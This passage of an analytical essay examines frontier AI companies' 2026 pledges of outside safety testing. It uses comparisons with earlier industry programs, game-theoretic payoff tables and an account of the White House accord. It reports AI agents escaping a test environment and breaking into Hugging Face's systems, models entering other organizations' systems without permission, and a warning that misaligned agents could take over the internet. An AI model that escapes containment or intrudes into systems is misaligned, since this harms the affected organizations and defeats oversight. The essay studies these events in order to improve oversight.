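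Of the five programs, Responsible Care is the only one without an outside check and the only one that attracted mainly the wrong companies. The theory predicts this, but it could be a coincidence, because there are only five programs and they differ in many ways. The White House commitments of 2023, which named no tester and set no penalty, resemble Responsible Care in most of these ways.

Formal sanctions seem to matter less than whether anyone reacts when a company goes without outside review. British officials did not punish companies for giving up an optional audit, but lenders could. HMOs had a more thorough review available than many AI companies have promised, yet most could ignore it because too few customers penalized them for staying silent.

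Publishing results works best when a company has to agree to it before knowing the results. An HMO that applied for accreditation could not hide a denial, but one with poor scores could drop out of the next release of scores. Publicity can also prompt a regulator to act. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a program publishes star ratings of factories' pollution, and J-PAL reports early evidence that a public rating makes a factory more likely to receive a legal notice.

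The evidence on who should pay auditors is less consistent. Gujarat's auditors misreported when the factories chose and paid them, but British companies also choose and pay their accountants, and credit raters still value the audits. British accountants can be sued and lose their professional licenses if they approve false accounts. No professional body can expel AI evaluators, so they are closer to Gujarat's auditors before the reform.

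### Where the comparison with AI weakens

King and Lenox had about 1,500 companies to compare, while only a handful develop frontier AI, so no statistical study will be able to separate the effect of a promise from the other differences between companies such as Anthropic and Google. But the nuclear institute's record suggests that a small industry is easier to watch, because a company cannot hide among hundreds of others. Frontier companies also have a reason to care about one another's precautions, since an accident at one could turn the public against AI and hurt them all. Unlike the nuclear operators, however, they are racing one another to release better products.

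AI evaluators also have no equivalent of a pollution reading. In Gujarat, someone could measure a factory's emissions again and compare the two figures, which made it possible to reward accuracy. A second AI evaluator can rerun a test and catch a misreported score, but if the test is poor, both evaluators will get the same misleading result. Rewarding agreement between evaluators might even discourage them from using a better test when they find one.

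The AI harms that matter most are rare and could be very large. King and Lenox measured routine emissions partly because accidents happen too rarely to reveal much about a company. Suppose a careless AI company has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. After five years without a catastrophe, an observer who started out 50 percent confident that the company was careful should be only 52 percent confident. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happen more often and might be a useful measure, as emissions were. Researchers would first have to show that companies with many small incidents are also more likely to have a large one.

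Most people who hear an AI company's promise are more like patients than lenders, because they cannot judge a technical report and may never learn that one is missing. In health care, large employers such as Xerox did some of this checking for their staff by requiring or requesting accreditation before they signed a contract with an HMO. Governments and large companies that buy AI could likewise ask for a named evaluator's published report, and buy from another company if there was none.

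## Whether rivals have a reason to match

Outside testing costs money and can delay a launch, so a company that allows it while its competitors do not may lose customers to them. Amodei's race to the top therefore works only if competitors have their own reason to follow the first company that allows outside testing.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to let outsiders test their models thoroughly and to hold back any that fail. If both do, each gains 15, because they lose about the same amount of time and both benefit when fewer accidents turn the public against AI. If neither does, each gains 0.

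If only one of the two companies tests, and the public learns nothing from its promise to do so, that company ends up at −20 because it pays for the tests and launches later. Its rival gains 25 by selling to customers who didn't want to wait.

Neither company then has a reason to test. If its rival tests, a company gets 25 by not testing and 15 by testing. If its rival does not test, it gets 0 by not testing and −20 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies end up at 0 although both would have preferred the 15 they would get if both tested.

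The outcome changes if the promise is informative. Customers, recruits and regulators then think better of a company that is the only one to test, which raises its payoff by 25, from −20 to 5. They also think less of its silent rival, whose payoff falls by 15, to 10. Each company then does better by testing, whatever the other does.

| The company's result | If its rival tests | If its rival does not |
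|---|---|---|
| Uninformative promise, company tests | 15 | −20 |
| Uninformative promise, company does not test | 25 | 0 |
| Informative promise, company tests | 15 | 5 |
| Informative promise, company does not test | 10 | 0 |

Most real promises are somewhere in between. If the two effects on reputation are three-quarters of their full size, a company that tests alone ends at −1.25, and one that stays silent while its rival tests ends at 13.75. Each company then wants to test if the other does, but not otherwise, and this holds whenever the effects are between two-thirds and four-fifths of full size. In that range, a company that firmly commits to testing before its rival decides can get the rival to test too, because the rival does better by matching (15 rather than 13.75 in the three-quarters example).

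The rival could also announce outside testing but give the evaluators only a few days and launch the model whatever they found. If the public could not tell the two companies' promises apart, the rival would keep its 25 and the company that really tested would be back at −20. A careful company that expected this would not go first.

If a popular promise is cheap talk, competitors can be expected to copy it quickly, since they lose nothing by agreeing. They might also respond quickly to an informative promise, so speed alone does not show which kind it is. Stronger evidence is whether they later copy the demanding terms, such as a named evaluator, deep access, the evaluator's right to publish, and a delay after a bad result.

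### The replies to Amodei

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators as the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree to safety standards and to limits on the speed of AI progress. In the third, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first step, which Amodei called the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

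Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman agreed about slowing down, called embedded evaluators a great idea, and said OpenAI would do the same and share more soon. An early account by 张, *死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Dario Amodei“全球放缓AI”呼吁*, listed Google and Meta as still silent. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

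Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had made his own proposal in July for an American-led standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment, and that these talks had begun before the events of September. Google's interest in outside testing was therefore not just a response to Amodei.

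More offers followed within days. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. Musk proposed that competitors test one another's models before release. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

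These replies commit the companies to very different degrees. Musk's post committed xAI to nothing. Supporting a bill commits OpenAI to little unless the bill passes, but then OpenAI would have to admit evaluators, as would everyone else. Altman's promise was more specific, but ten days later OpenAI still had not named an evaluator or said what access one would get.

Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This was the company's most expensive step that month, though it was not about testing. However, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up less by staying off the stock market.

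Anthropic began to carry out the demanding part of its pledge in October, when the METR team started work inside the company, although it kept the power to require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI matched part of this by letting METR examine its internal monitoring, but only in a single project.

### The White House accord

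On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. They accepted four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

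- Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. For now the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

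The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. By December 31, each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

| Term | Amodei's pledge, September 12 | Accord, September 29 | Deadlines, December 3 |
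|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | an outside team, with METR as an example | an independent external auditor or evaluator | an external auditor |
| Access | like an employee's | none specified | none specified |
| When | continuing, including during training | no dates | hiring by December 31; no date for finishing |
| Who learns the results | the public, since evaluators may publish | a committee of the company's board | no right to publish added |
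| After a bad result | evaluators can report incidents | the company fixes the problem, with no deadline | no delay or penalty added |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by making the company's own board responsible for fixing what an auditor finds. But the board could let the company launch a model before it has fixed the problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had warned two weeks earlier that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She told Rubio-Licht that these should include mandatory repairs and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks.

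The December deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may then meet on the day the standards are due, before the auditor has had time to test anything against them. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on December 31, give it little access, and still be keeping its promise a year later.

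Under the accord, the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for the companies to hire one "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm could meet the first description by reviewing a company's procedures, but the second seems to require someone who can test a model. If the companies choose different readings, they will all report success on work that isn't comparable.

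Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The dates make a failure easier to notice. From January 1, anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal would be informative. But the companies agreed to announce only the timetable, so they could hire an auditor without naming it publicly.

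By December 6, Anthropic appeared to be the only signatory that had named outside evaluators with continuing access. It cited the accord when it announced them in October, and it can meet the December deadline with evaluators it already has. The other signatories still had more than three weeks before the deadline, so their silence was not yet informative.

The accord may even make it harder to tell the companies apart. All six signed the same text, which requires less of Anthropic than its own pledge did. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the other signatories, so it has much less to lose if an audit delays one of its models. This is a pooling outcome, in which different companies send the same signal, so outsiders will learn something only from companies that do more than the accord requires.

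### Why the companies matched

Reputation is the explanation that fits the informative version of the game. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). A chief executive who said nothing after Amodei's essay might have looked reckless. But reputation explains only why the others replied, since most of the public would not know whether an evaluator had good access.

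Recruiting, Amodei's main example, probably works too slowly to explain same-day replies, because candidates take weeks or months to choose between offers. Competition for recruits could still lead rivals to copy the more demanding terms later. Pressure from existing employees might work faster. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that week with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and executives elsewhere may have worried that their own staff would do the same.

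Government pressure explains the accord better than it explains the first replies. According to 张, Trump had told reporters the week before Amodei's essay that he was not worried about AI causing human extinction, and people familiar with the matter thought serious government action before the November elections was very unlikely. On September 12, the companies therefore had little reason to fear government action. Seventeen days later, Trump was under pressure over AI agents that had hacked other companies' systems, and six companies signed the same text at the White House.

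The companies also had reasons to please the president. He supported their data centers, which were unpopular in many communities, and he was resisting new safety rules. If a company signed mainly for those reasons, its signature shows that it values good relations with the government, which a careless company values as much as a careful one.

A shock that affected every company could also make them act alike without copying each other. In July, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Altman said slowing down had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI had already paused some training in August.

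The shock is probably the best explanation for the first replies, because it accounts for why they came so quickly, why talks on a standards body were already under way, and why OpenAI slowed down before anyone asked it to. It also weakens the case for a race to the top, because OpenAI might have invited outside evaluators that autumn even if Anthropic had not. Amodei's essay may still have affected what OpenAI promised, since Altman adopted Anthropic's idea of employee-like access.

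These explanations predict different things about 2027. If the shock of the incident was the main cause, companies should lose interest as it fades, unless another incident occurs. If the main cause was government pressure, they should do what the White House asks and little more. If reputation or recruiting matters most, some of Anthropic's competitors should name their evaluators and let them publish, even though the accord requires neither.

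### Why rivals may distrust a true warning

Amodei's essay contained a warning as well as a promise. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. If competitors believed him, they would have a reason to be careful apart from reputation. But they also had a reason to suspect him of exaggerating, because Anthropic would benefit if they slowed down and it did not.

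*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyzes this problem using a model of two competing AI companies. Each has a private system that warns it of danger, and then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The model has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Because the companies fear losing their place in the race, they demand so much evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. The second is that a company can undermine trust in all shared evidence if it discloses its own selectively to make the danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

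A true warning can fail if the company receiving it distrusts the sender. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance of serious danger. Its rival always warns when the danger is real, but also warns half the time when it is not, to slow the company down. After a warning, the company should put the chance of danger at only 33 percent. If it could check the evidence and catch nine out of ten false warnings, a warning that passed the check should raise its estimate to 83 percent.

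The Hugging Face incident was unusually good evidence because none of the companies had to take a competitor's word for it. It happened at OpenAI, so OpenAI could check the facts itself and had no reason to think Anthropic had invented them. Anthropic and Meta could compare the outside investigators' published account with incidents of their own. This may be why the companies agreed so readily in September.

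Most evidence of danger is harder to share. If Anthropic found that a new training method made its models deceptive, a competitor could verify this only by learning about the method, which might help it catch up. Musk's proposal that competitors test one another's models would avoid part of this problem, because a competitor can learn much about a model's behavior without seeing how its developer trained it. Competitors also have the skill and the motive to find faults. But they would have a reason to exaggerate them, and they could not see the internal risks that embedded evaluators are meant to catch.

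An evaluator with access to several companies might be a better solution, because it could confirm a company's warning without revealing the trade secrets behind it. The other companies would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, though, and they would still have more reason to act if they could check the evidence themselves.

### Anthropic's own pace

METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the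 acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Amodei's account is more consistent than ABC News implied when it contrasted this finding with his calls to slow down. In his September essay, he gave the acceleration as his first reason for concern and said it was happening at Anthropic. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was admitting evaluators, and the METR team that produced the estimate was at Anthropic before the essay appeared.

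The estimate also mostly covers the wrong period for judging whether Anthropic kept its word. It covers roughly the year after October 2025, and METR's staff finished their work on October 29, less than seven weeks after the essay. Anthropic announced the delay to its next-generation model only after that. A second estimate in the spring of 2027 would be a much better test of whether the company had slowed down.

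Even so, competitors had good reason to be wary of slowing down. A company that did so in September because of Amodei's essay would have lost ground to Anthropic, which was moving faster than ever. It would have been the lone tester at −20, with Anthropic as the rival at 25. Anthropic's pledge gave competitors a reason to match it on outside evaluators, but not to slow down, since Anthropic had not yet slowed down itself.

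Anthropic's redactions also kept competitors from checking most of the evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to the company about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee an unredacted copy. She accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

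This is an example of the problem in the early-warning model. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is among the most important warnings a company could give, but details that would convince a competitor might also show it how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from OpenAI, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models and could in principle receive evidence in confidence.

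### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Many of the companies' promises have the form "we will if they will". Anthropic's second and third steps depend on other companies or governments, and its safety policy includes clauses about what competitors do. A conditional promise protects a careful company from ending up at −20. In the range where each company wants to test only if the other does, such a promise may be enough to get both to test. But if each waits for the other to start, it's possible that neither will ever test, even though both have kept their promises.

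Careless companies can also imitate conditional promises at a lower expected cost. In the earlier worked example, a promise that was certain to cause a delay cost a careless company 125 and earned it a reputation worth 100. If the company has to keep the promise only when its competitors do the same, and it expects a 50 percent chance that they will, the expected cost falls to 62.50. A careless company would then gain by making the promise. The promise deters careless companies only if the chance that competitors do the same is at least 80 percent.

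Conditions that cover a whole industry are rarely very likely to be met. Suppose a company will slow down only if six others agree to do the same, and each is 90 percent likely to agree, independently of the rest. The chance that all six agree is 53 percent. With ten others, it is 35 percent. A company that wants to sound careful without slowing down can therefore make its promise conditional on every rival agreeing.

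A narrower condition would be more credible. For example, a company could promise that once any two named competitors let their evaluators publish without company approval, it will do the same within 60 days. Outsiders could check whether the condition had been met, and one reluctant company could not release all the others from their promises.

Each company can also make its testing conditional on its rival's. Suppose two companies play the uninformative version of the game again with each new model, and each will stop testing for good if the other stops. A company that stops gains 10 once, by getting 25 instead of 15, and then loses 15 with every later model. It does better to keep testing if there is at least a 40 percent chance after each model that the race will continue to another model. The two companies can then sustain testing even if the public pays no attention.

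This arrangement works only if each company finds out quickly when the other stops, and evaluators inside both companies could help with that. It also depends on how long the companies expect the race to last. A company that thinks its next model will give it a decisive lead has little to fear from what its competitor does afterward. Promises to match are therefore weakest when companies believe AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, which is when Amodei most wants them to slow down.

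Antitrust law is another obstacle to joint promises. Amodei wants a narrow waiver from the American government that would let companies discuss safety, but no such waiver is available in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal protection it offers for standards agreed among competitors is for sustainability standards. A company that admits evaluators on its own needs no waiver, which may be one reason Anthropic took its first step alone but not its second.

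A law requiring every company to admit evaluators would meet each company's condition that its rivals do the same. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is in effect a promise to admit evaluators if Congress makes its rivals admit them too. This is more credible than a promise to admit them once rivals volunteer to, but only if OpenAI keeps supporting the bill as it gets closer to passing.

### Companies outside the accord

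Microsoft and Amazon signed the White House commitments in 2023 but not the 2026 accord. Either company may have refused to sign or may not have been asked, so their absence is weak evidence of carelessness. But if a promise of outside testing were as informative as it is in the second version of the game, both would now be losing some customers or recruits to the companies that signed. Researchers could look for such a loss once the signatories have published some results, since customers have little to compare until then.

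No Chinese developer signed the accord either, although Zhipu had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. Chinese companies may have less to gain from a reputation for care among American customers and regulators. Suppose a Chinese company loses only 5 in reputation by staying silent, instead of 15. If an American competitor tests, the Chinese company would then get 20 by staying silent and only 15 by matching. The American competitor would still test, because it gets 5 by testing alone and nothing by not testing.

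Chinese competition is therefore a weaker argument against outside testing than against slowing down, because hosting an evaluator barely reduces a company's lead, while a long delay could reduce it a great deal. The argument is stronger when the company also promises to hold a model back after a bad result. When each company would test only if the other did, a Chinese company that will never test gives American companies a reason not to start.

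Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement that both countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself would be harder still. Musk wants "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part in his plan for competitors to test one another's models. Each side would then have evidence it had gathered itself, but American companies might hesitate to let Chinese companies examine an unreleased model, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American ones.

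The White House has taken a more modest step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Reports of past incidents are easier to believe than forecasts, especially if the other country has seen something similar. The Hugging Face incident persuaded American competitors partly for that reason, and a Chinese developer that had lost control of its own agents might also find an American report of the same problem convincing.
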